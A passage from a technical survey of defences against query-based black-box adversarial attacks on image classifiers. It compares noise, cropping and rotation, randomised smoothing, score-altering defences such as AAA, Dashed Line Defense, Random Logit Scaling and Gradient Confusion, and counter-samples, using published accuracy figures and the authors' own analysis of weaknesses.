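Other label-only attacks are less sensitive to noise. RayS searches a discrete set of directions for the one that changes the label over the shortest distance. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 12.0% with noise added to the picture and 14.4% with noise added to the features, lower than any score-based attack in the same paper achieved without repeating queries. Another label-only attack, SignFlip, left accuracy above 80% under either defence, so a defender who tested only SignFlip would badly overestimate the protection. Random noise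 may even give label-only attackers a substitute for the scores they lack, because an attacker can send one picture many times and use the percentage of "cat" labels, say 70%, as a score.

### Random crops and rotations

*Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) replaced the noise with one of two transformations. One crops the picture to a random part, with a crop limit of 80%, and enlarges that part to full size. The other rotates the picture by a random angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction. Both move any small change made to the picture to a slightly different place each time.

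They used adversarially trained networks throughout, so their results do not show how well cropping or rotation would work without adversarial training. Their attacker ran 10,000 steps of Square Attack, first with ten repeats (100,000 queries) and later with 50 (500,000 queries). The perturbation budget was 0.05 in the maximum norm. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Test pictures and network | Repeats | Adversarial training only | With noise | With crops | With rotation |
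|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 10 | 32.2% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10 | 9.8% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50 | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 50 | 48.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.2% |

Ali and colleagues used different networks for 10 and 50 repeats, so their table doesn't establish their conclusion that noise is much more vulnerable to 50 repeats than their transformations are. The table's clearest result is the transformations' advantage of 7 to 9 percentage points on ImageNet. This may be because cropping and rotation weaken the signal as well as adding noise, and averaging removes only the noise. For example, a small square that helps the attacker in one position may not help in the next.

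These figures also depend on voting. The defended network classified 10 or 50 random versions of each picture and combined the results, so each answer took 10 or 50 times as much computation. When Ali and colleagues used a single version on the ResNet-18, accuracy under attack was 37.4% with noise, 39.0% with rotation and 26.4% with crops. Random cropping was then worse than no transformation. An attack that sends thousands of pictures succeeds if just one random crop is misclassified. On ImageNet, cropping and rotation both helped even without voting, raising accuracy on 200 pictures from 10.5% to 24.0% and 26.0% respectively.

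To exclude errors that happened by chance, Ali and colleagues also ran attacks that continued after the first wrong label, then classified each final picture by a vote over 100 random versions of it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 54.3% with noise and about 63% with either transformation.

### Why the published figures differ

The following results all come from Square Attack on ImageNet, against networks with noise added to the picture and no adversarial training.

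| Measured by | Network | Noise | Query cap | Attack failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Bokobza and Mirsky | ResNet-50 | Enough to cost 2.2 points of clean accuracy | 10,000 | 23% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Enough to cost about 2 points | 10,000 | About 51% |
| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-50 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 46% |
| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-50 | 0.02 | 2,500 | 53% |
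| Fu and colleagues | MaxViT-T | 0.02 | 2,500 | 73% |
| Javeri and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 17% |

The query budget does not explain the difference in results. Javeri and colleagues allowed the fewest queries, yet the attack failed far less often than in Fu and colleagues' tests. Nguyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries lowered their ResNet-50's accuracy only from 41.1% to 39.8%. Square Attack uses smaller squares as it progresses, and the changes they cause are soon lost in the noise. More queries help mainly if the attacker uses them to repeat the same queries.

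Larger squares also help the attacker. Against a noise-defended ViT on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues reduced accuracy from 63.0% to 47.1% by starting with squares that covered 30% of the image instead of 5%. Qin and colleagues tuned the square size and the number of repeats, which probably partly explains why their accuracy figure was as low as 10%.

When Fu and colleagues doubled the noise level, the failure rate rose by 6.9 percentage points on the WideResNet-50, 4.0 on a RegNet and 1.7 on the MaxViT-T. The noise also caused errors on up to 4.3% of the pictures before any attack.

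The choice of network matters much more. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy under attack ranged from 17.8% for VGG19 to 66.0% for DeiT, with the same attack and query budget and about the same loss of clean accuracy. Javeri and colleagues found a similar gap with the bandit attack, which succeeded on 45.56% of pictures against a noise-defended ResNet-50 and 25.13% against a vision transformer. Even networks with the same name can differ. Nguyen and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 80.37% of clean pictures correctly, compared with about 75% for those of Qin and of Bokobza and Mirsky, so it was probably trained differently.

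The figures also depend on whether an attack counts as successful after a single wrong label or only after a wrong majority vote. On Ali and colleagues' ResNet-18, taking a vote over 50 noisy versions of each input, instead of classifying one, raised accuracy under attack from 37.4% to 46.1%.

### Voting with a proof

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, classifies a picture by a vote over many noisy copies. It is not designed to hide anything from the attacker, and Qin and colleagues point out that voting even makes an attacker's gradient estimates more accurate. But the defender can prove that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of the picture, so no number of queries can find one there.

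Suppose noise with standard deviation σ leaves the network's label at "cat" with probability p, and p is more than one half. The winning label then stays "cat" for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst possible network. An attacker who shifts the picture by a distance r also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The shift does most damage if the boundary of the "cat" region is flat and at right angles to it. In that case, the probability of "cat" falls from p to

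Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces the probability from 0.90 to about 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to one half. For a region of any other shape, the probability falls by no more than this, so the guarantee holds for every network and every method of attack, including adaptive ones. Fu and colleagues nevertheless list randomised smoothing among defences that often fail under adaptive attacks.

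The service has to estimate p from a sample. Even if all n copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this limits the provable radius as follows.

| Network runs per picture, all with the same label | Lower limit on p | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Running the network a thousand times as often multiplies the radius by only about 2.5. Increasing σ extends the radius with less computation, but the network must then classify much noisier images, which lowers its accuracy.

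The same proof would guarantee little protection for the ordinary noise defences. With ν = 0.02 and p = 0.999, the radius is 0.06, and this holds only if the service takes a vote. Smoothing at σ = 0.5 does not cover the attacks in the tests above either. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 0.05 moves it a Euclidean distance of 19.4, about 30 times the radius of 0.64. Covering that distance with p = 0.9 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 15, on pictures whose values run from 0 to 1.

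## 2022–2026: changing the scores that the model returns

Adding noise to a picture sometimes changes the label the model gives it. A service can avoid this by classifying the picture as usual and altering only the scores it returns. The top class keeps the highest score, so honest users get the same label as before, but an attacker can no longer rely on the scores to tell whether a change to the picture helped the attack.

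Most of these defences alter the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The difference between two classes' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the top logit leads by 5, the top class is about 148 (e⁵) times as probable as the second most probable class, compared with about 2.7 times for a lead of 1.

### Making progress look like failure

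Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, divided the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and reversed the order within each one. Their defence, AAA, takes the margin L between the top two logits. In its linear version, it aims to return

2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. They set τ to 6, so for true margins between 0 and 6 the formula is simply 6 − L.

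Suppose an attacker's change lowers the true margin from 5 to 4. The service returns a margin of 1 before the change and 2 after it, so the attacker discards the change as a failure. The attacker keeps a change that raises the true margin from 4 to 5, because the returned margin falls. The search therefore drifts towards a true margin of 6, where the returned margin is almost 0. From there, only a single change large enough to flip the label would look like an improvement.

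The service uses numerical optimisation to find suitable logits and to move the top probability towards a better calibrated value. On a CIFAR-10 network, the optimisation increased the time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

Chen and colleagues first tested AAA against attackers who did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 94.8% to 0.1%. Accuracy under the same attack was 80.6% with the linear version of AAA, 67.4% with adversarial training and 49.2% with random noise. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, AAA raised accuracy under attack from 9.3% to 62.5%. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy with AAA on CIFAR-10 came in the first 100 queries, after which accuracy was 81.4%. The next 2,400 queries lowered it by only 0.8 points.

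### Searching in both directions

An attacker can beat the linear version by looking for changes that raise the returned margin. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 57.3%. They responded with a version based on a sine wave, which returns

L − ατ sin(2π(L − c)/τ),

where c is the middle of the interval and α is 0.7. As the true margin falls from 6 to 0, the returned margin first falls to about 0.2, then rises to about 5.8, then falls again to 0. An attacker who only minimises gets stuck at the low point, where the true margin is still 4.3. One who only maximises gets stuck at a high point. With 100 queries, the reversed attack left 76.4% accuracy.

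The alternating attack by Fu and colleagues escapes both traps by changing direction after 23 consecutive failed proposals. With up to 2,500 queries per picture, it reduced the accuracy of RegNet-Y, an ImageNet classifier, from 79.9% to 17.5% against the linear version. Against the sine version, as mentioned earlier, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. The sine version may have held up better because the returned margin rises on both sides of its low point, so an attacker moving away from that point can go the wrong way. In the linear version, a rising margin within an interval always means progress.

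Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) describe the same idea in *Random Logit Scaling* and call it Pendulum. They tested it against the sine version on a CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. Square Attack's success rate rose from 45.8% to 81.4% when it changed direction after ten failures. Successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries, up from 115, and would cost about $4.40 per picture at Google's 2019 price.

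### Two branches in every interval

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead the attacker in both directions. AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, accepted their paper for 2026. Let b be the start of the interval that contains the true margin L, and h a number between 0 and 1. The service returns one of two values:

- upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)
- lower branch: b + hτ − h(L − b)

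As the true margin falls, the returned margin falls on the upper branch and rises on the lower branch. Fu and colleagues set τ to 6 and h to 0.3, and cut each interval into strips 0.12 wide that alternate between the branches. The table gives returned margins in the lowest interval, without AAA's calibration.

| True margin | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line, upper branch | Dashed Line, lower branch |
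|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.36 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.36 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.64 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.64 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With these strips, a true margin of 5.1 is on the upper branch and a true margin of 4 is on the lower. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5.1 to 4 sees the returned margin fall from 5.37 to 0.6, and keeps the change. Every true margin between 0 and 4 produces a returned margin above 0.6, so any further reduction in the true margin looks like a failure. Maximising the returned margin instead doesn't reliably help, because on the upper branch it rises with the true margin.

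Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the ordinary attack for a randomised version, in which the service chooses the upper branch with probability p at each query. They assume that the clean picture's true margin is at least τ and that no single proposal changes the margin by ε or more. Even with unlimited queries, the attack then succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋.

The attacker has to cross the last interval in steps shorter than ε, and every step must land on the upper branch to avoid the trap. (In the proof, the trap is also inescapable in higher intervals. This is wrong, because a small step across a boundary escapes it, but the limit depends only on the last interval.) With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 1 in 2,048. With ε = 2 it is 25%, and for any ε above 3 it is 100%, so the limit rules nothing out.

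The next table gives accuracy after attacks of up to 2,500 queries with a perturbation budget of 0.05, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that an undefended WideResNet-50 classified correctly. Fu and colleagues used four variants of Square Attack. In simulated annealing, the attacker sometimes accepts changes that seem to weaken the attack, with a probability that declines over time.

| Variant of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
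|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses when it stalls | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepts half of the changes that look harmful | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The ordinary attack still fooled the defended network on 27.7% of pictures, far more than the theorem suggests for small steps. But Square Attack starts with stripes that change every pixel value by the full 0.05, which can shift the margin by several units or flip the label at once. Some pictures probably also start with a margin below 6, which the theorem doesn't cover.

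The simulated annealing results suggest how many pictures the network misclassifies after changes chosen with little help from the scores. At its starting temperature, this attack has a 79% chance of accepting a change that appears to worsen the margin by 6, so its search is almost random. It still fooled the network on 41.9% of pictures without a defence and 39.1% with Dashed Line Defense. Changing the scores cannot prevent this kind of success, because the attacker only needs to notice that the label has changed.

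Fu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average number of times the reversing attack must change direction. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, that average is at least five. At 23 failed proposals per reversal, five reversals take only 115 of the 2,500 queries, so the theorem doesn't explain why reversing failed in the experiment.

### Recovering the true margin

The formulas given by Fu and colleagues imply that an attacker can tell which branch a returned margin came from, although they argue otherwise. In the lowest interval, the lower branch returns at most 1.8 and the upper branch returns at least 1.8. An attacker who sees 0.6 therefore knows that it came from the lower branch and that the true margin is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3, or 4. A returned margin of 5.3 must come from the upper branch, so the true margin is (5.3 − 1.8)/0.7, or 5. In higher intervals, the attacker first subtracts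 the start of the interval.

An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore convert every answer back into the true margin, with no extra queries, and run the ordinary attack, which reduced the undefended WideResNet-50 to 1.6% accuracy. None of the four variants in the table makes this conversion, so 60.9% is only the lowest accuracy among those variants, and an informed attacker might push it lower.

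Keeping the settings secret would give little protection. At any true margin, the two branches differ by exactly the distance from the start of the interval. In the example, 5.3 − 0.3 is 5, and 4.6 − 0.6 is 4. Because the strips are so narrow, an attacker can find nearly identical pictures on different branches and estimate this distance from the difference between their returned values. The attacker can then work out h and τ from the lower-branch values. In the example, lowering the true margin from 5 to 4 raises the returned value from 0.3 to 0.6, so h is 0.3. Rounding the scores would make these calculations less accurate, but would also give other users less precise scores.

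Fu and colleagues describe a related attack on the randomised version. The attacker sends the same picture until two different margins come back, then takes the larger one as the upper branch. When p is 0.5, this takes three queries on average (the paper gives five). Fu and colleagues therefore prefer the deterministic version, which always gives the same answer for the same picture, but this does not stop an attacker from inverting the formulas.

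The linear version of AAA is even easier to invert, because applying its formula twice gives the original margin. The calibration step makes the result approximate.

### Scaling the scores at random

Random Logit Scaling (RLS), the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all the logits by a positive number m, which it draws afresh for each query. If p₁ and p₂ are the original probabilities of two classes, the returned probabilities have the ratio

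(p₁/p₂)ᵐ,

so the order of the classes never changes. With two classes at 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4. If m is 0.5, the service returns about 67% and 33%, and if m is 5, it returns 99.9% and 0.1%. The attacker can't tell whether a score moved because of the picture or because of m.

Dashtbani and colleagues drew m uniformly from 0.5 to 10 or from 0.5 to 1,000. The table gives the success rates of standard attacks with a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries.

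| Defence | CIFAR-10, NES | CIFAR-10, Square Attack | ImageNet, NES | ImageNet, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Noise in the picture, ν = 0.02 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 83.8% | 75.5% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 79.4% | 59.9% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 73.0% | 43.1% | 56.9% | 48.5% |

The figures vary between the paper's tables. For Square Attack on the same CIFAR-10 network with the narrower range, other tables give 56% and 69%, though the 69% comes from all 10,000 test images instead of 1,000.

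The wide range protects better because it removes nearly all information from the scores. In the two-class example, m is above 5 in 99.5% of queries, so the service almost always returns more than 99.9% for the top class. The defended network's calibration error confirms this. It was 4.48%, and a service that always reported 100% confidence would have had an error of 4.47%, the share of pictures that the network misclassifies. An attacker therefore mostly learns only the label. On ImageNet, the successful Square Attacks needed an average of 14 queries, so most probably succeeded through their opening guesses.

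An attacker who knows about RLS can send each picture several times and average the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues gave this attacker up to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Ten repeats raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% with the narrower range and from 36.3% to 42.5% with the wide range. With 25 to 100 repeats, it succeeded on 62% to 76% of pictures. Adding noise to the picture was a weaker defence than RLS at every number of repeats.

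If a defence multiplies every logit by the same number m, an attacker can cancel its effect without the extra queries that averaging needs. Suppose the true logits are 4 for "cat", 3 for "fox" and 0 for "dog". The service returns 8, 6 and 0 if m is 2, and 28, 21 and 0 if m is 7. Whatever the value of m, the lead of "cat" over "fox" is one quarter of its lead over "dog". The attacker can minimise this ratio instead of the margin, because m does not affect it and it reaches 0 exactly where the margin does.

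This calculation works directly in the setting that Dashtbani and colleagues assume, where the service returns the scaled logits and the attacker knows the defence but not m. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can take logarithms of their ratios and do the same calculation, unless the smaller probabilities have been rounded to zero, as they often would be with m in the hundreds. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that enough repeated observations could defeat RLS, but they did not test an attack that cancels m within a single answer.

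### Pointing the attacker in another direction

AAA and Dashed Line Defense change the size of the margin without considering how it depends on individual pixels. Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense uses that dependence. For every query, the service computes the true gradient of the margin between the top two probabilities. It then looks for altered probabilities whose margin would have a gradient pointing as far from the true one as possible. To make this practical, they assume that the altered logits respond to each pixel as the real ones do. On ImageNet, they alter only 20 of the 1,000 scores. Unlike the other three defences, this one needs access to the network's parameters.

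Let θ be the angle, in radians, between the true gradient g and the gradient g̃ that the returned scores suggest. For a short step in a random direction, the two gradients disagree about whether the step helps with probability θ/π. Javeri and colleagues add a correction for longer steps. If every query goes through the defence, then

P(wrong comparison) ≥ θ/π − (μd/√(2π)) · (K/‖g‖ + K̃/‖g̃‖),

where μ is the step size, d is the number of values in the picture, and K and K̃ limit how fast the two gradients change.

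On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the angle during an attack averaged about 25 to 28 degrees, compared with 8 to 10 degrees for AAA. If we ignore the correction, the larger angles mean errors in 14% to 16% of comparisons. But a step along a gradient that is 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of a step along the true one. This should slow an attacker only slightly, so the angle can't explain most of the protection that Javeri and colleagues measured.

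The correction can also make the bound useless. For a 224 by 224 colour picture and μ = 0.01, the factor μd/√(2π) is about 600. At 28 degrees, the bound is above zero only if the sum in the last brackets is below about 0.00026, so the margin must be almost perfectly linear. The bound also assumes normally distributed directions, whereas Square Attack uses squares. A separate theorem about gradient estimation gives only an upper limit on the attacker's remaining error, which is also a weakness of Qin and colleagues' theory of noise defences.

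The experiments are more encouraging. Javeri and colleagues tested attackers who did not adapt to the defence, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, Gradient Confusion cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, while the sine version of AAA cut it to 43.4% and RLS to 47.3%. Successful attacks took only 11 queries on average, so again most of them probably needed little guidance from the scores. AAA did better on a vision transformer, where Square Attack succeeded on 26.7% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 33.8% against Gradient Confusion.

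Javeri and colleagues report that the defence makes each query take about 15% longer. This seems low, because computing a gradient usually takes at least as long as classifying the picture. The figure may therefore depend heavily on their hardware or code.

The defence distorts the probabilities considerably. It limits the sum of the changes to all the probabilities to 0.5 during the optimisation, but the service then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and restores the original top class if necessary. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the changes added up to 0.58 on average, which means that 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others. The maximum was 1.25. The average was 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for RLS.

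### An adaptive attack that did worse than the ordinary one

Javeri and colleagues also ran two modified versions of Square Attack against the vision transformer. One averages ten answers to each query, and the other, Pendulum, switches direction after ten failures. The table also includes results for the ordinary Square Attack against the two defences that always give the same answer to the same picture.

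| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | With averaging | With Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 26.7% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Gradient Confusion | 33.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Javeri and colleagues report that the strongest adaptive attack on Gradient Confusion succeeds 30.1% of the time. However, an attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, which succeeds 33.8% of the time in their experiments, so the worst-case success rate should be at least 33.8% if the settings match.

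The adaptive results of 24.0% and 21.9% probably use the maximum norm, as the 33.8% does. Both tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and the same type of transformer, but the adaptive results come without a stated norm, perturbation budget or query cap. Under the Euclidean norm, the ordinary attack succeeded on only 12.4% of pictures against Gradient Confusion and 10.9% against AAA. Averaging identical answers cannot double an attack's success rate, so the adaptive results would make little sense under that norm. They fit the maximum norm well, because averaging wastes nine queries out of ten, leaving the attacker with fewer steps and so a lower success rate.

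Neither modification suits Gradient Confusion. Averaging removes randomness, which this defence does not have, and Pendulum exploits the regular rises and falls of AAA's scores. The test therefore shows that two attacks designed for other defences do no better than the ordinary one. It provides very little evidence about attacks designed for Gradient Confusion.

Such an attacker might start with the ImageNet scores that the defence doesn't alter. Before rescaling, 980 of the 1,000 scores are unchanged, and rescaling divides them all by the same number, so the ratios between them stay exact. The attacker could choose one of these 980 classes and raise its score relative to the others, at least until the score is close enough to the top for the defence to alter it.

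The comparison with RLS also becomes less clear. Averaging succeeded on 36.2% of pictures against RLS, which looks clearly worse than 30.1% but is only 2.4 points worse than 33.8%, a gap that could easily be chance on 1,000 pictures.

### Why label-only attacks work as before

All four defences aim to preserve the label that the undefended model gives to every picture, including adversarial pictures. If a defence never changes a label, the decision boundary stays the same, and so does the set of adversarial examples within any perturbation budget.

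A defence that changes the scores but leaves every label the same does not affect label-only attacks. A label-only attack chooses each query using only the labels received so far and perhaps some random numbers. If the same attack runs on the defended and undefended services with the same random numbers, its first query is identical on both and gets the same label. Each later query is therefore identical too, and the attack finds the same adversarial example after the same number of queries.

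Defences that change the scores but preserve the labels offer limited protection, because an attacker can ignore the scores and use only the labels. HopSkipJump, which works this way, came well within the usual perturbation budget of 0.05 on more than half of its test pictures after 5,000 queries, and it would do the same under any defence that preserves labels. Those queries would cost $7.50, compared with about 20 cents for a successful Square Attack on an undefended network.

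Chen et al. and Dashtbani et al. both state that their defences do not stop label-only attacks, but argue that these attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks need dozens. This argument is fair if the attacker has many pictures to alter or a small query budget, but weaker if one successful picture is worth more than a few dollars.

Transfer attacks also remain possible, because altering the scores does not stop an example that fools a surrogate from crossing the victim's decision boundary. Chen and colleagues tested their linear defence against QueryNet, which trains surrogate models on the victim's outputs. After 2,500 queries, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.6%, compared with 80.6% under Square Attack.

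A defender can partly close this gap by also changing the model. When Chen and colleagues added AAA to an adversarially trained network, its accuracy under Square Attack rose from 67.4% to 80.1%. Any extra resistance the combination has to label-only attacks comes from the adversarial training, which also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 87.0%.

### Users who need the scores

A service whose customers need only labels can stop returning scores. Attackers are then limited to label-only and transfer attacks, which no label-preserving defence could have stopped. Altering the scores is useful only if some customers need them, so it matters how well the altered scores serve those customers.

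Scores are well calibrated if, for example, the model is right on 80% of the pictures it labels with 80% confidence. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping pictures with similar confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaging the gaps. The linear version of AAA reduced this error from 3.52% to 2.46% on Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Part of this improvement may come from temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one fixed number. AAA uses it to set its targets, but an undefended service could apply it too.

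An average over thousands of pictures can hide large errors in individual scores. Dashed Line Defense, for example, changes true margins of 5.0 and 5.1 to 0.30 and 5.37. If only two classes have noticeable probability, the network is 99.3% confident in the first picture and 99.4% in the second, but the service reports 57% and 99.5%. AAA's linear version has similar jumps where two intervals meet. It assigns true margins of 5.9 and 6.1 targets of 0.1 and 11.9, which correspond to confidences of 52% and almost 100%. The calibration step would raise the 52% only to about 72%.

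RLS can give different scores for the same picture. For example, the photo archive files a picture under "Night" if the score exceeds 0.8. If the true scores are 0.7 for "Night" and 0.3 for one other label, and m is between 0.5 and 10, the returned "Night" score exceeds 0.8 whenever m is above about 1.64. The archive would then wrongly file the picture under "Night" 88% of the time.

Dashtbani and colleagues recommend RLS mainly for services where the label matters more than the confidence score. They say a misleading score could do harm in cases such as medical decisions and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

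## 2024–2025: counter-samples, a transformation aimed at the attacker's search

AAA and the defences that followed it distort the scores after the model has classified the picture. Bokobza and Mirsky's defence misleads the attacker by changing the picture before the model classifies it. For each query, the service builds a counter-sample, a nearby picture that works against the attacker's search, and returns the model's answer for that picture instead. Bokobza and Mirsky released a preprint in March 2024 and a journal version in August 2025.

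When a picture arrives, the service does the following.

1. Add random noise to every value.
2. Classify the result and note the predicted class ŷ.
3. Compute the gradient of the network's training loss for ŷ, and move the picture a short step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture has moved k times.
5. Return the model's scores for the final picture.

If L is the loss and α the step size, each move replaces the current picture x with

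x − α ∇L(f(x), ŷ).

The loss is normally minus the logarithm of the predicted class's probability, so each move raises that probability and the picture keeps its label. Bokobza and Mirsky used ten moves, with α at 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet.

### The asymmetry argument

Bokobza and Mirsky describe the contest as a game that favours the defender. The attacker has to estimate the gradient from the returned scores, while the service has the parameters and can compute it exactly. The service can also take several steps in the opposite direction for every query, whereas an attacker often needs many queries for one step. NES, for example, sends 50 queries before it updates the picture once, and in that time the service takes 500 steps. The attacker must also keep every pixel value within the legal range, but the service can ignore that limit because nobody sees the counter-sample.

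This account of the game omits the fact that the service stores nothing. Each of its steps back applies to only one query and leaves the attacker's copy of the image unchanged. After 100 useful changes, that copy is 100 changes closer to the decision boundary, however many steps the service took. The service's steps also do not normally move the image across the boundary. They can therefore stop an attack only by hiding which changes are useful, and a simple example shows that this depends on the size of the steps.

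### A classifier with two classes

The following example is an invented one and does not come from Bokobza and Mirsky. A classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog", and its margin m is the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog". The margin is a linear function of the picture, so its gradient g is the same everywhere. Without noise, one step of the defence returns the margin

m + cσ(−m), with c = α‖g‖².

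Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, and σ(−m) is the probability the model assigns to "dog". The service therefore moves a picture furthest when the model's confidence is low and hardly at all when it is high.

| True margin | Returned margin, c = 16 | Returned margin, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

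With c = 16, the returned margin falls as an attacker lowers the true margin from 6 to about 2.6. If the attacker lowers the true margin further, the returned margin rises, so the search stalls there, much as it does against AAA.

With c = 2, the returned margin falls whenever the true margin m falls. The slope of the formula is 1 − cσ(m)σ(−m), and σ(m)σ(−m) is never more than one quarter, so the slope is positive whenever c is below 4. The defence then preserves the order of all margins, and an attacker can still tell which of two inputs has the smaller margin. Taking more steps of the same size does not help, because each step also preserves the order.

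A rough estimate suggests that c is large enough to mislead a search on ordinary networks. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Inception V3, a white-box attack needed an average Euclidean change of 0.37. If a change of that length removes a margin of 5, the gradient has an average length of at least 13.5, and with α = 0.1, c is about 18. The margin of 5 is a guess, and Bokobza and Mirsky used a different network. By the same estimate, if the gradient were one third as long, c would be about 2, and these settings would no longer mislead a search. Adversarial training tends to flatten the gradient, so a defender who adds counter-samples to an adversarially trained network may need larger steps.

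Bokobza and Mirsky varied the number of steps, k, from 1 to 50 and saw no significant effect. The example also fits this result, since with c = 16 a second step would raise a returned margin of 3.7 only to 4.1, and a margin of 8 by less than 0.01.

An attacker who knows about the low point could reverse the search, as in the attacks on AAA, but might move back towards the original picture by mistake, as with AAA's sine version. In the linear example, it is more reliable to move the picture by the full budget in both directions along the estimated gradient, send both results and see whether either changes the label. This works because the returned score depends on the picture only through m, so the estimated gradient always lies along the true one, although it may point backwards. A real network's gradient changes direction from place to place, so the gradient measured at the counter-sample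 may not lie along the one the attacker needs. The 2024 preprint's adaptive strategies include neither attack.

### Failure rates against ten attacks

Bokobza and Mirsky tested counter-samples on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-20 and on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. They used ten standard untargeted attacks, with a budget of 0.05 in the maximum norm and at most 10,000 queries per image. The attacks ran against the defended service but did not use any knowledge of the defence. For comparison, Bokobza and Mirsky also attacked networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on changes of 8/255. Every row of the table except the first gives attack failure rates. The last three attacks use only labels.

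| | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, counter-samples | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, adversarial training | ImageNet, counter-samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.1% | 85% | 91.2% | 75% | 47.7% | 74.3% |
| NES | 0 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.070 | 0.706 | 0.658 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 0 | 0.822 | 0.730 | 0.125 | 0.771 | 0.851 |
| Bandit | 0 | 0.607 | 0.491 | 0.010 | 0.465 | 0.594 |
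| SignHunter | 0 | 0.381 | 0.650 | 0 | 0.433 | 0.761 |
| Parsimonious Attack | 0 | 0.377 | 0.810 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.800 |
| SimBA | 0 | 0.414 | 0.861 | 0.238 | 0.949 | 0.873 |
| Square Attack | 0 | 0.450 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.392 | 0.519 |
| SignOPT | 0.024 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.162 | 0.924 | 0.962 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.152 | 0.922 | 0.485 | 0.600 | 0.926 | 0.794 |
| GeoDA | 0.130 | 0.734 | 0.662 | 0.112 | 0.811 | 0.696 |

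Counter-samples reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on either dataset. The average failure rate of the seven score-based attacks was 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on ImageNet, compared with about 0.30 and 0.46 for the two noise defences. Square Attack was the most successful against counter-samples on both datasets, fooling the model on about half of the images, probably in part because its initial stripes can change a label immediately. Bokobza and Mirsky acknowledge that an attacker may cross the decision boundary on the first attempt.

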